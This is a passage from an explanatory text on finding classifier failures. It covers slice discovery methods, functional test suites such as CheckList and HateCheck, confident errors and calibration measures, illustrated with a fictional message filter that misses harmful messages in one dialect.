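Testing more slices also produces more false alarms. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 slices on which the filter does no worse than elsewhere, and counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it at most 5% of the time. About ten slices will look like failures. Small slices can show high miss rates by chance. If 200 slices each contain five harmful messages and the true miss rate is 10% in all of them, one or two will probably have three or more misses.

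The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Seah and colleagues ran eight tests, so they required a probability below 0.625%. For 200 tests the limit would be 0.025%. The 60 misses in 100 would easily meet that limit, but 3 in 5 would not, since a 10% miss rate would produce at least that many about 0.9% of the time. The correction therefore makes real failures in small slices harder to confirm, and it still doesn't rule out odd results from small numbers. After applying it, Seah and colleagues found that the model seemed to detect the most dangerous form of pneumothorax significantly better in patients without a drain. They thought this was probably because the test set had only 49 cases of that form.

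### Slices defined after looking at the errors

Evaluators can't always list the important slices in advance. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures don't always match the information developers have about each case. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that slicing by recorded categories misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical records leave out. So evaluators read through the errors, or use slice discovery algorithms to group similar ones, and then describe what the errors have in common.

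The danger is that someone who has seen the errors can define a slice to fit them. In the extreme case, "the 100 messages that the filter missed" is a slice with a miss rate of 100%, but it doesn't help predict whether the filter will miss the next message. Less obviously, a moderator might notice that eight missed messages mention the weather and report a weather problem without checking how many such messages the filter caught.

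Johnson and colleagues tested how well people can identify where a model underperforms by looking at groups of its errors. They showed 15 participants groups of images on which an object detection model had made many errors. The participants gave 180 descriptions of where they thought the model underperformed. The researchers then gathered new images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. Descriptions based on groups chosen by slice discovery algorithms were correct more often than those based on random errors. But the number of images in a group that matched a description did not predict whether the description was correct. A group of errors can look coherent even though the model does well on most other images of the same kind.

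A slice defined after looking at the errors can still be real, but it needs a test on new cases. The pneumothorax slice began as one radiologist's observation about a set of errors. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* later reported the same pattern in a separate test of a similar model, which did poorly on cases without a chest tube and notably better on cases with one. The operator of the fictional filter could collect another 100 harmful messages in the dialect and count the misses. About 60 misses again would be good evidence that the slice is real, however it was first found.

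### People who belong to several slices

In the "Gender Shades" test, Microsoft's program had error rates of 10.7% on women, 12.9% on darker-skinned people and 20.8% on darker-skinned women. A darker-skinned woman belongs to all three slices. The rate for women is an average of 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 20.8% for darker-skinned women, so it describes neither group well. An audit by gender alone, or by skin type alone, would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

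Evaluators have reason to limit how finely they divide the data. Ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a slice can require, exclude or ignore, give 59,048 possible slices. Most would contain few people or none, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce thousands of false findings.

Overlapping slices can also make an attribute appear to cause errors when it doesn't. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful dialect messages and 120 of the other harmful messages are very short, and length has no effect on the filter. The filter misses 48 of the 80 and about 5 of the 120, so its miss rate for short messages is about 27%. An evaluator who looked only at length would conclude that short length causes misses. Comparing short and long messages within the dialect, and again outside it, would show that length makes no difference.

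*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* makes this kind of adjustment for breast X-rays, where race, age and breast density are related to one another. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, was still associated with more misses after the researchers adjusted for these three factors. Neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with misses.

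No calculation can settle which slice's miss rate is right for a particular person. An evaluator can use the most specific slice with enough cases for a narrow interval. But another evaluator who recorded different attributes might give the same person a different rate, and both rates could be correct for the groups measured.

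## Methods for finding systematic misses

The operator of the fictional filter could calculate a 60% miss rate for the dialect only because someone had noted which messages were in the dialect. Test sets rarely come with such notes. Without them, the 60 missed dialect messages are mixed in with 40 other misses, and nobody may notice what they have in common. Evaluators can look for slices like this by writing tests for failures they expect, or by running an algorithm that searches a labelled test set for groups of similar errors.

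### Writing tests for expected failures

Software engineers often test a program by giving it inputs with known correct outputs, without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2020 paper by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (not the study of toxic comments with the same title described earlier), applies this idea to models that process language. Its method, CheckList, starts from a table whose rows are capabilities the model should have, such as handling negation, typos or people's names, and whose columns are three types of test.

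A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known labels. For example, a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative should not call "The food is not poor" negative. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city named in a complaint to an airline, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame" to a message, which should not make its score more positive. The last two types compare the model's answers before and after the change, so they work on unlabelled messages.

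Evaluators produce many test cases from templates with blanks, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Five options for each blank give 125 sentences. The failure rate is the share of these that the model gets wrong.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment models sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The three models failed on 90% to 100% of sentences with a negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT, a research model, failed on 85% of them, although it was right on 91.5% of the film reviews in its own test data that contained a negation. Real reviews presumably contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can score well on reviews with negations even when it handles negation badly.

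CheckList also helped people who had not designed it. Microsoft's team already had a benchmark for negation, but found many unknown bugs in a five-hour session. In another experiment, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had only six people, but most of the gain seems to have come from reminding people what to test.

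### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite of this kind for hate speech. They used earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate to list 59 functions, each a type of content that a model should classify correctly. They kept 29, leaving out functions that needed context beyond a single English text and those where people disagree about what is hateful, such as humour.

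Eighteen of the functions are types of hate, including threats, slurs and misspelled abuse. The other 11 are types of harmless text that resemble hate. These include reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use in a friendly or proud way, and counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate to condemn it. The researchers made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, so a model that only reacts to certain words will get one of the two wrong.

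Most of the 3,901 original cases came from templates with a blank for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five annotators labelled each case. For 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and all other cases from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

HateCheck tested four hate speech detection models in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets. The others were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat.

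| Share classified correctly | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
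| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

SiftNinja did well on most harmless cases because it labeled nearly everything harmless, yet it still flagged four-fifths of the reclaimed slurs as hateful. The other three models distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing, but mostly failed when a few words reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase.

The first BERT model was right on only 35% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each other group. These cases differ only in the group they name, so harder messages can't explain the gap. The second BERT model had its lowest score, 37%, on cases about disabled people. Since the two models have the same design, the difference probably comes from their training data.

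The percentages don't estimate how often a model would make mistakes on a real platform. Over two-thirds of the test cases are hateful, and the harmless ones are deliberately confusing, so Perspective would not have flagged half of all ordinary posts. Röttger and colleagues also point out that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

### Later tests of moderation systems

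*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 functions in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adds Southeast Asian languages with little training data. It also reviews attempts to have language models write test cases. The models can supply more varied phrasing, but without close checking they produce wording that doesn't suit the culture or subtly change a sentence's intent, which could make its label wrong.

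*Lost in Moderation* (2025) finds that commercial moderation services flag too much in some areas and too little in others. It also reports that earlier functional tests of Perspective did not cover dialects or implicit hate. The fictional filter could have passed all of those tests and still missed 60% of the harmful messages in the dialect.

Reclaimed slurs remain a problem for newer systems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation on uses of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. In the original HateCheck tests, three of the four models failed all 19 cases with a slur reclaimed by Black speakers. The two sets of tests differ too much to show whether systems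 have improved.

Invented sentences may also not resemble real messages. An evaluator who suspects a failure can instead look for real cases that fit the suspicion, but this is hard if nobody has recorded the relevant property. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, examined 20 popular evaluation projects and found that people almost always sliced the data by existing annotations or by something easy to compute, such as text length. Their tool, SemSlicer, lets the evaluator name a slice, such as texts related to Muslims, and has a language model decide whether each text belongs. This finds texts that a search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss. One text it found was a complaint about Turkey's ruling party, which shows how much such a slice depends on what counts as "related".

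### Searching for slices with Domino

Evaluators can use slice discovery algorithms without first suspecting a particular kind of failure. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a well-known three-step method for images and medical recordings.

First, Domino converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases get similar lists. It uses a model trained on pairs of inputs and texts, such as images and their captions, so the embedding of a photo of a dog in snow is close to the embedding of the words "a dog in snow".

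Second, it sorts the cases into clusters. Ordinary clustering would use only the embeddings, but Domino also uses each case's true label and the classifier's prediction. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, who adapted the method for chest X-rays, give the quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

Here Sⱼ is a cluster, and uᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, label and prediction of case i. P(Sⱼ) is the share of cases in the cluster, and P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) measures how well the case's content fits the cluster. The part in square brackets is larger when the case's label and prediction are common in the cluster. The exponent γ sets the weight of this part. If γ is 0, the algorithm groups cases by content alone. If γ is large, it strongly favours clusters whose members share a label and a prediction, so it groups misses together even if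 their content is less alike.

For the fictional filter, one cluster might contain most of the 60 missed dialect messages, because they have similar vocabulary, they are all harmful and the filter called them all benign. The 40 harmful dialect messages that the filter caught might form another cluster.

Third, Domino describes each cluster in words by comparing the cluster's average embedding with the embeddings of many candidate phrases and choosing a close match.

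Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice it should find. They created most of the failures by making a subtype rare in the training data, linking the label to another feature, or giving a subtype many wrong labels. In other settings they simulated a classifier's predictions. Domino identified the slice in 36% of settings, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

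To score a setting, the researchers took the algorithm's cluster that best matched the planted slice and counted how many of that cluster's top ten cases belonged to the slice. The other clusters didn't affect the score, even if they were misleading. The 36% is therefore closer to sensitivity than precision. It measures how often Domino found a planted slice, but not how often a slice it reports is real.

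### Tagging cases before grouping them

When images are clustered by their embeddings, a cluster may have no good description. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) found in *PRIME* that images with similar embeddings sometimes share few describable features, while images that share many can be far apart. They therefore tag every image with words first, then look for combinations of tags on which accuracy drops. One classifier recognised 86% of apes overall, but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". To keep irrelevant words out of the description, they require every tag in a combination to make the images noticeably harder for the classifier.

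*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and to give each image one tag per attribute. The algorithm then goes through combinations of tags and reports groups of images on which accuracy is more than 20 points below the overall figure. Adding a tag cannot make a group larger, so once a group has fewer than 10 images, the algorithm can skip all narrower versions of it.

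Because the tags define the group, the description fits every image in it, apart from tagging mistakes. When a method clusters the images first and then describes each cluster, the description may not fit every image. Chen and colleagues cite "a photo of skiing at sandal" as a description that one such method produced.

HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for a single classifier on photographs of five kinds of bear. One slice consisted of white teddy bears that were not holding anything, which the classifier confused with polar bears. The slices represent fewer than 1,086 separate failures. With 20 attributes, each image would belong to 1,140 different three-tag combinations, so many of the slices must overlap heavily. Others are probably due to chance. If the classifier's true accuracy on a ten-image slice is 78%, about what it scored on separate test images, its measured accuracy will still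 be more than 20 points lower about 5% of the time, and the algorithm checks a great many slices.

Retraining gives some evidence that the slices are useful. Adding 500 images chosen from the weakest slices raised the classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random images.

Comparing the slices of several models can also help explain a failure. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by only 31% among three classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly struggled with images that are hard in themselves, and that the classifiers' failures depended more on their training data. This is plausible, although models could also share failures because they were trained on similar data.

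### Adding medical reports and vision-language models

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit tested whether a Domino-style search works better when it also uses radiologists' reports and each X-ray's metadata. They used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and planted three failures. In the first, the classifier learned to link medical devices with the absence of a collapsed lung. In the second, the training data included very few side views of enlarged hearts. In the third, 30% of the abnormal frontal films were mislabeled in training. The figures below are the average share of a cluster's top ten cases that belonged to the planted slice. The first row gives the share among all misclassified films, without clustering.

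| Information used | Link with devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The best score, 0.91, is less impressive because the metadata show whether a film is a side view, so a simple table of miss rates by view would also have revealed the failure. On the films with wrong labels, searching by image alone was no better than picking misclassified films at random.

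The method also lists words that are unusually common in the reports and metadata of the misclassified films. For the frontal films, the most distinctive word was "portable", because films from portable machines are usually frontal. A hospital that concluded its portable machines were causing the errors might replace them, when the fault lay in the labels of frontal films.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, applied vision-language models, which process both images and text, to a classifier of dog breeds and another of military vehicles. They subtracted the average embedding of each breed or vehicle type so that a clustering algorithm would group images by their surroundings instead. The algorithm left 469 of 887 dog photographs outside any cluster, and the reported accuracies imply that these accounted for about half of the classifier's errors.

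The weakest of the nine clusters had an accuracy of 71%, compared with 90% overall. Its description mentioned blur and cluttered backgrounds, a plausible explanation for the errors. However, the result is weak evidence of a systematic miss because the cluster contained only 14 photographs, of which the classifier got four wrong. A group of 14 with average difficulty would have at least four errors about 4% of the time, and there were nine clusters in which this could have happened.

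The method did better when the researchers added artificial snow, rain, blur and other obstructions to the dog photographs. It sorted all of them into three clusters, mostly by type of obstruction. It was less useful for 289 images of vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine, where the clusters mostly matched the source videos. The classifier's accuracy was only 44% on one cluster, which came almost entirely from the video with the poorest picture quality, but the automatic description didn't include picture quality.

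People can also guide a search while it runs. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied an algorithm that selects online comments for a person to label as inside or outside a given slice. It learned to recognise comments about women or Christians from a few hundred labels, but it improved little on slices defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness, with fewer than 1,000. A dialect with distinctive words would probably be one of the easier slices to recognise.

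### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A group of similar errors is useful only if someone can use it to say correctly where else the model will fail. Johnson and colleagues tested this in the study mentioned earlier, in which 15 computer science students wrote 180 descriptions of where a model underperformed. Each description was based on a group of 20 images of one type of object, such as trains or broccoli, with the model's misses marked. Three students described each group. Forty of the groups came from two discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the other 20 were random selections of misses.

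The researchers found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the descriptions and counted a description as correct if the performance gap on those images was at least 20 points.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images in the group that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random misses was statistically significant. Participants were right about a third of the time without any algorithm, so Domino roughly doubled their success rate. Even so, a team that acted on every description from Domino's groups would waste effort on about one in four.

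The groups from PlaneSpot and Domino looked equally coherent, but descriptions of PlaneSpot's groups were correct much less often. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups.

The way the algorithms select cases helps to explain this. Suppose that, besides missing the eight messages about the weather in the earlier example, the filter caught 72 other harmful messages on that topic, so its miss rate there is the usual 10%. An algorithm that uses predictions can put the eight misses in one cluster and the other 72 messages in another. Someone who sees only the first cluster will wrongly suspect that the filter does worse on messages about the weather.

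Participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups and three different descriptions for 30%. Specialists looking at images from their own field might agree more often.

### Scoring algorithms on known failures

Most evaluations of discovery algorithms use failures that the researchers planted or already knew about. Johnson and colleagues object that this only tests whether an algorithm can rediscover known failures. Planted slices may also be unusually easy to find and name, since researchers define them using properties that the dataset already records. Eyuboglu and colleagues mention that a trained classifier may also have real weaknesses besides the planted one. An algorithm that found one of those would get no credit.

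Scores also vary greatly between tests. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of Domino's top ten cases were correct on a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, but only about a quarter were correct on a more varied set with planted links between objects and backgrounds.

The same researchers built a benchmark from failures that nobody had planted. They ran four object detectors and a model that outlines objects on about 12,000 photographs. Three computer vision specialists studied the errors and defined 42 slices, such as dumpsters that look like trucks and bicycles partly hidden by a person. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices and correcting the labels.

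The GH-ESD method has a language model propose possible failures, partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each proposal, and GH-ESD keeps a proposal only if the error rate rises with the score. The comparison includes objects that the tested model got right, which guards against drawing conclusions from errors alone. GH-ESD rejected the proposal "very distant cars", a seemingly obvious difficulty, because the error rate showed no consistent trend.

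On the object detection part of the benchmark, 73% of GH-ESD's top ten cases for each slice were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, of which 74% were related to a slice the specialists had defined, and together these covered 90% of the specialists' slices. HiBug2 proposed 3,666 slices, of which 36% were related, and these covered 71%. The comparison of proposed slices may favour GH-ESD, because Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed GH-ESD's slices and also judged which slices were related to the specialists'.

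The benchmark avoids the artificiality of planted failures, but it still includes only known ones. The researchers replaced all the models' answers outside the 42 slices with correct ones. If the models also failed on wheelchairs, for example, and the specialists hadn't noticed, an algorithm could not find that failure because the benchmark no longer contains it. Johnson and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues used new images to check the slices an algorithm reported, which doesn't require a list of known failures. This method shows how many of the reported slices are real, but not how many real ones the algorithm missed.

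### Failures that neither approach can find

Written tests cover only what someone thought to test, and a search covers only what is in the labelled data. If senders start using a new code word for a threat, the filter may miss it every time without either method revealing the problem. HiBug2 looks for weaknesses outside its data by swapping tags in known error slices, or by asking a language model for other groups that are likely to cause trouble. The bear classifier's accuracy was on average 7.6% lower on the groups produced by swapping tags and 18.4% lower on those suggested by the language model, so some of these predictions were useful. But both techniques start from the same list of attributes, and a weakness that involves none of them would remain hidden.

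Searching the test data can't reveal some failures because every relevant case shares the same feature. If all the skin cancers in a test set have surgeon's ink around them, no search can find a slice of cancers without ink. An invariance test that removes the ink would expose the classifier's reliance on it, but someone has to suspect the ink first. Other slices depend on facts outside the case, such as whether the sender of a message is a former partner of the recipient. Unless someone has recorded those facts, an algorithm can't group messages by them, and a test made of single sentences can't represent them.

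Both approaches also rely on someone knowing the right answers. If the people who label the fictional test set mistake threats in the dialect for jokes, the filter's misses will count as correct, and a search won't reveal that the filter fails on the dialect. A written test would reveal the problem only if its author understood the dialect better than the labelers did.

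## Confident errors

The fictional filter let 8,650 messages through. For 8,000 of them, its confidence that the message was benign was at least 95%, but 60 of those messages were harmful. Another 40 harmful messages were among the 650 with lower confidence. If the operator sends only the doubtful cases to a moderator, the moderator may catch the 40, but the 60 will reach their targets.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, use two terms from Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary, to distinguish such errors. Known unknowns are errors that come with low confidence, so people have a reason to look for them. Unknown unknowns are errors that come with high confidence, so the output gives no hint that anything is wrong. (Some authors also count right answers with low confidence as known unknowns.)

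The term "unknown unknown" can mislead because it describes the classifier's output, not what people know. A harmful dialect message that the filter labels benign with 99% confidence is an unknown unknown even if the operator has known for years that the filter fails on the dialect. "Confident error" is clearer, and the confidence cut-off for the filter here is 95%.

### Paying people to beat the machine

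Confident errors are hard to find by random sampling. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a company that checks web pages for hate speech so that its clients' advertisements don't appear next to it. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If the classifier is right on 95% of the pages in each category, someone would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms. Checking the answers with the lowest confidence finds errors faster, but it finds only known unknowns, which are errors on pages where the classifier was already unsure.

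The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to submit web addresses that the classifier would get wrong. At first, participants waited up to a few hours for other people to judge their pages, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed them the classifier's answer immediately. Most participants responded by submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed, and some cheated by disputing every answer. The researchers therefore split the task in two, one for each type of error, and made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents.

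They compared the game with a common form of quality control, in which people check a sample drawn equally from each level of confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the players' submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, errors made up 16% of the sampled pages and more than 25% of the players' submissions. About a quarter of the errors players found were offensive pages that the classifier labeled benign with 100% confidence.

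The error rates may overstate the game's efficiency. Players saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could discard pages it got right, which the 27% excludes. The high share of fully confident errors is better evidence, since the classifier was nearly undecided on most of its errors in the sampled pages.

The errors that players found also had something in common. The researchers trained a new model to distinguish the offensive pages that players had found from the harmless ones, and it did well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. The same model did badly on the errors from the sample, so the two methods seem to find different weaknesses.

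Later projects kept the idea of a contest. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge to find photographs that image classifiers got wrong. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives people more guidance. It approximates the model's confident answers with simple rules and asks people to find exceptions.

### Searching with a limited number of labels

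*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first algorithm for finding confident errors. It needs only a classifier's answers and confidence, a set of unlabelled cases, and a person who can label a limited number of them. The user chooses the answer that would be harmful if wrong, such as "benign" for a message filter, and the algorithm searches the cases where the classifier gave that answer with confidence above 65%.

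The method assumes that confident errors cluster together. Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may learn to use colour and ignore whiskers and noses. It will then confidently label most white dogs as cats. The method also assumes that the data contain some feature that distinguishes the errors. If nothing in the data distinguished dialect messages from others, the search would do no better than picking messages at random.

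The algorithm first divides the cases into groups. It generates many candidate descriptions, each a combination of feature values, and repeatedly picks the one that best balances covering many remaining cases with forming a good group. A good group contains cases with similar features and similar confidence, differs from the other groups, and has a short description.

It then decides which groups to sample, treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. Here each group is a machine, and each label costs a coin. The search proceeds as follows:

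1. Pick one random case from every group and ask the person for its label.
2. Record a reward for each case, which is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, minus a small charge for the labelling effort.
3. For each group, add the average reward so far to a bonus for uncertainty, √(2 ln N / Nᵢ), where N is the total number of cases checked and Nᵢ is the number from that group.
4. Pick the next case from the group with the highest sum, and repeat until the labels run out.

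The bonus is large for groups with few checked cases, so the algorithm can return to a group even if early checks find few errors there. The algorithm also gives less weight to a group's older results as its unchecked cases run out, because a group that once had many errors may have few left.

The fictional operator could use this search on the 8,000 messages that the filter confidently labelled benign. A hundred random checks would find fewer than one harmful message on average. Of these messages, 300 are in the dialect and 45 of those are harmful, so a hundred random checks among the 300 would find about 15. If one of the algorithm's groups matched the dialect, the search would check that group more often after finding a few harmful messages there.

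Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, product reviews and photographs of cats and dogs. They either removed some kinds of case from the training data or trained on a different kind of product. On the photographs, the method achieved a higher total reward than checking images at random, those with the least confident answers, or those least like the training data. It sampled heavily from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and soon sampled less from a group of white cats, which the training data included.

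Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, point out that the search gets the same reward for the tenth nearly identical error as for the first error of a new kind, so it tends to keep finding similar errors. When they used the same reward on photographs of cats and dogs, most of the first errors found were tabby cats near a cage. They propose rewarding a set of errors according to how much of the data lies close to at least one error in the set. An operator who wants to know where the filter is unsafe would learn more from one error in each of five slices than from five errors in the dialect.

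### Errors that a classifier ought to make

Maurer and Bennette (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. They argue that errors above a confidence cut-off such as 65% may show only that the classifier is working as it should. If its confidence is accurate, 35% of its answers at 65% confidence will be wrong, so finding such errors reveals nothing beyond what its confidence already implied.

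They propose comparing the errors found with the number to expect. An answer with confidence c has a probability of 1 − c of being wrong, if the confidence is accurate, so the expected number of errors is the sum of these probabilities. The standardized discovery ratio is:

errors found / Σ(1 − c)

If a classifier gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.7, the expected number of errors is 30. The ratio of actual to expected errors is 1 if 30 answers are wrong and 2 if 60 are wrong. A ratio of 2 suggests that the classifier is overconfident on the cases checked. The measure is adapted from medicine, where researchers compare the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk.

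Maurer and Bennette also designed a search that rewards errors more at higher confidence. On two of four datasets, where overconfidence was greatest just above the cut-off, it did about as well as the earlier searches. On the photographs of cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the bandit search.

A fixed cut-off is still useful, though the objection is right about what a search reveals. Suppose the operator never shows moderators messages that the filter calls benign with at least 95% confidence. Then all 60 harmful messages above that level reach their targets, whether or not the filter's confidence was accurate. The operator can use the count of confident errors to see how much harm this rule lets through, and the ratio to see where the filter's confidence is misleading.

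### Calibration and expected calibration error

Both the ratio and the objection depend on calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, for example, about 80 should be right. No finite test set contains enough answers at each exact level to check this, so evaluators sort the answers into bins, such as 0.90 to 0.95 and 0.95 to 1. For each bin B, they compare the share of right answers, acc(B), with the average confidence, conf(B). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

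ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Here |B| is the number of answers in the bin and n is the total number of answers. The maximum calibration error is the largest difference in any bin. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses. Evaluators can apply these measures to any classifier that reports confidence, including the guard models that screen language models' inputs and outputs.

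A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. The filter that flags nothing is right on 90% of the test set, so its ECE would be zero if its confidence were always 0.9.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much more overconfident. They suggest that this happens because a network that already gets almost all its training cases right can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. The study dates from 2017, so an operator should measure a current classifier's calibration instead of assuming that it is overconfident.

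### How good overall calibration can hide overconfidence

Suppose the filter's average confidence on the 8,000 messages was 99.25%, both for dialect messages and for the rest. A well-calibrated filter would then be wrong on 0.75% of the 8,000, or 60 messages, which is the number that were harmful.

| Called benign with at least 95% confidence | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful | Expected errors | Discovery ratio |
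|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 300 | 45 | 15% | 2.25 | 20 |
| All others | 7,700 | 15 | 0.2% | 57.75 | 0.26 |
| Total | 8,000 | 60 | 0.75% | 60 | 1 |

On messages in the dialect, the filter made 20 times as many errors as its confidence implied. On other messages it was slightly underconfident, and the two deviations cancel out. With all 8,000 messages in one bin, the expected calibration error is zero, but for the dialect messages alone it is about 14 percentage points. Narrower bins wouldn't reveal the problem if dialect messages made up the same small share of each bin.

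The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed average. Even if the filter's confidence had been exactly 95% on all 300 dialect messages, only 15 errors would have been expected, a third of the number found. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for the share of harmful messages is about 11% to 19%.

A message in the dialect that the classifier calls benign with 99% confidence has roughly a one in seven chance of being harmful. An operator who looked only at overall calibration would put that chance at about 1%.

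### Temperature scaling

When a classifier is overconfident in general, the most popular remedy is temperature scaling, which adjusts every probability using a single number, the temperature T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that it amounts to raising the probability of each category to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

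new pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident. With two categories and a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.67. A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect.

Developers choose the temperature that minimises cross-entropy on labelled cases the classifier hasn't seen. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true category, so it penalises confident errors heavily. A case adds 4.6 to the sum if the classifier gave the true category a probability of 0.01, but only 0.9 if it gave a probability of 0.4. Mattei and Loureiro warn about very small sets of labelled cases. If the classifier happens to get all of them right, cross-entropy is lowest at a temperature of zero, which would make the classifier completely certain of every answer. Developers can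 prevent this by not allowing temperatures below 1.

Temperature scaling never changes which category is most probable, so a classifier that picks the most probable category keeps the same answers and accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other method in a broad family of linear adjustments has this property. But temperature scaling can change the answers of a filter whose threshold isn't 0.5. With the threshold of 0.09 from the earlier cost example, the filter lets through a message that scores 0.03. At a temperature of 2, the score rises to 0.15, and the filter flags it.

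A single temperature can't correct the problem with the dialect. A dialect message and an ordinary message that both have a confidence of 0.99 will still have the same confidence as each other after scaling. The fictional filter's confidence is right on average, so the best temperature would be close to 1 and would leave the figures almost unchanged. The operator could fit a separate temperature for the dialect, but only after discovering the problem and collecting enough labelled dialect messages.

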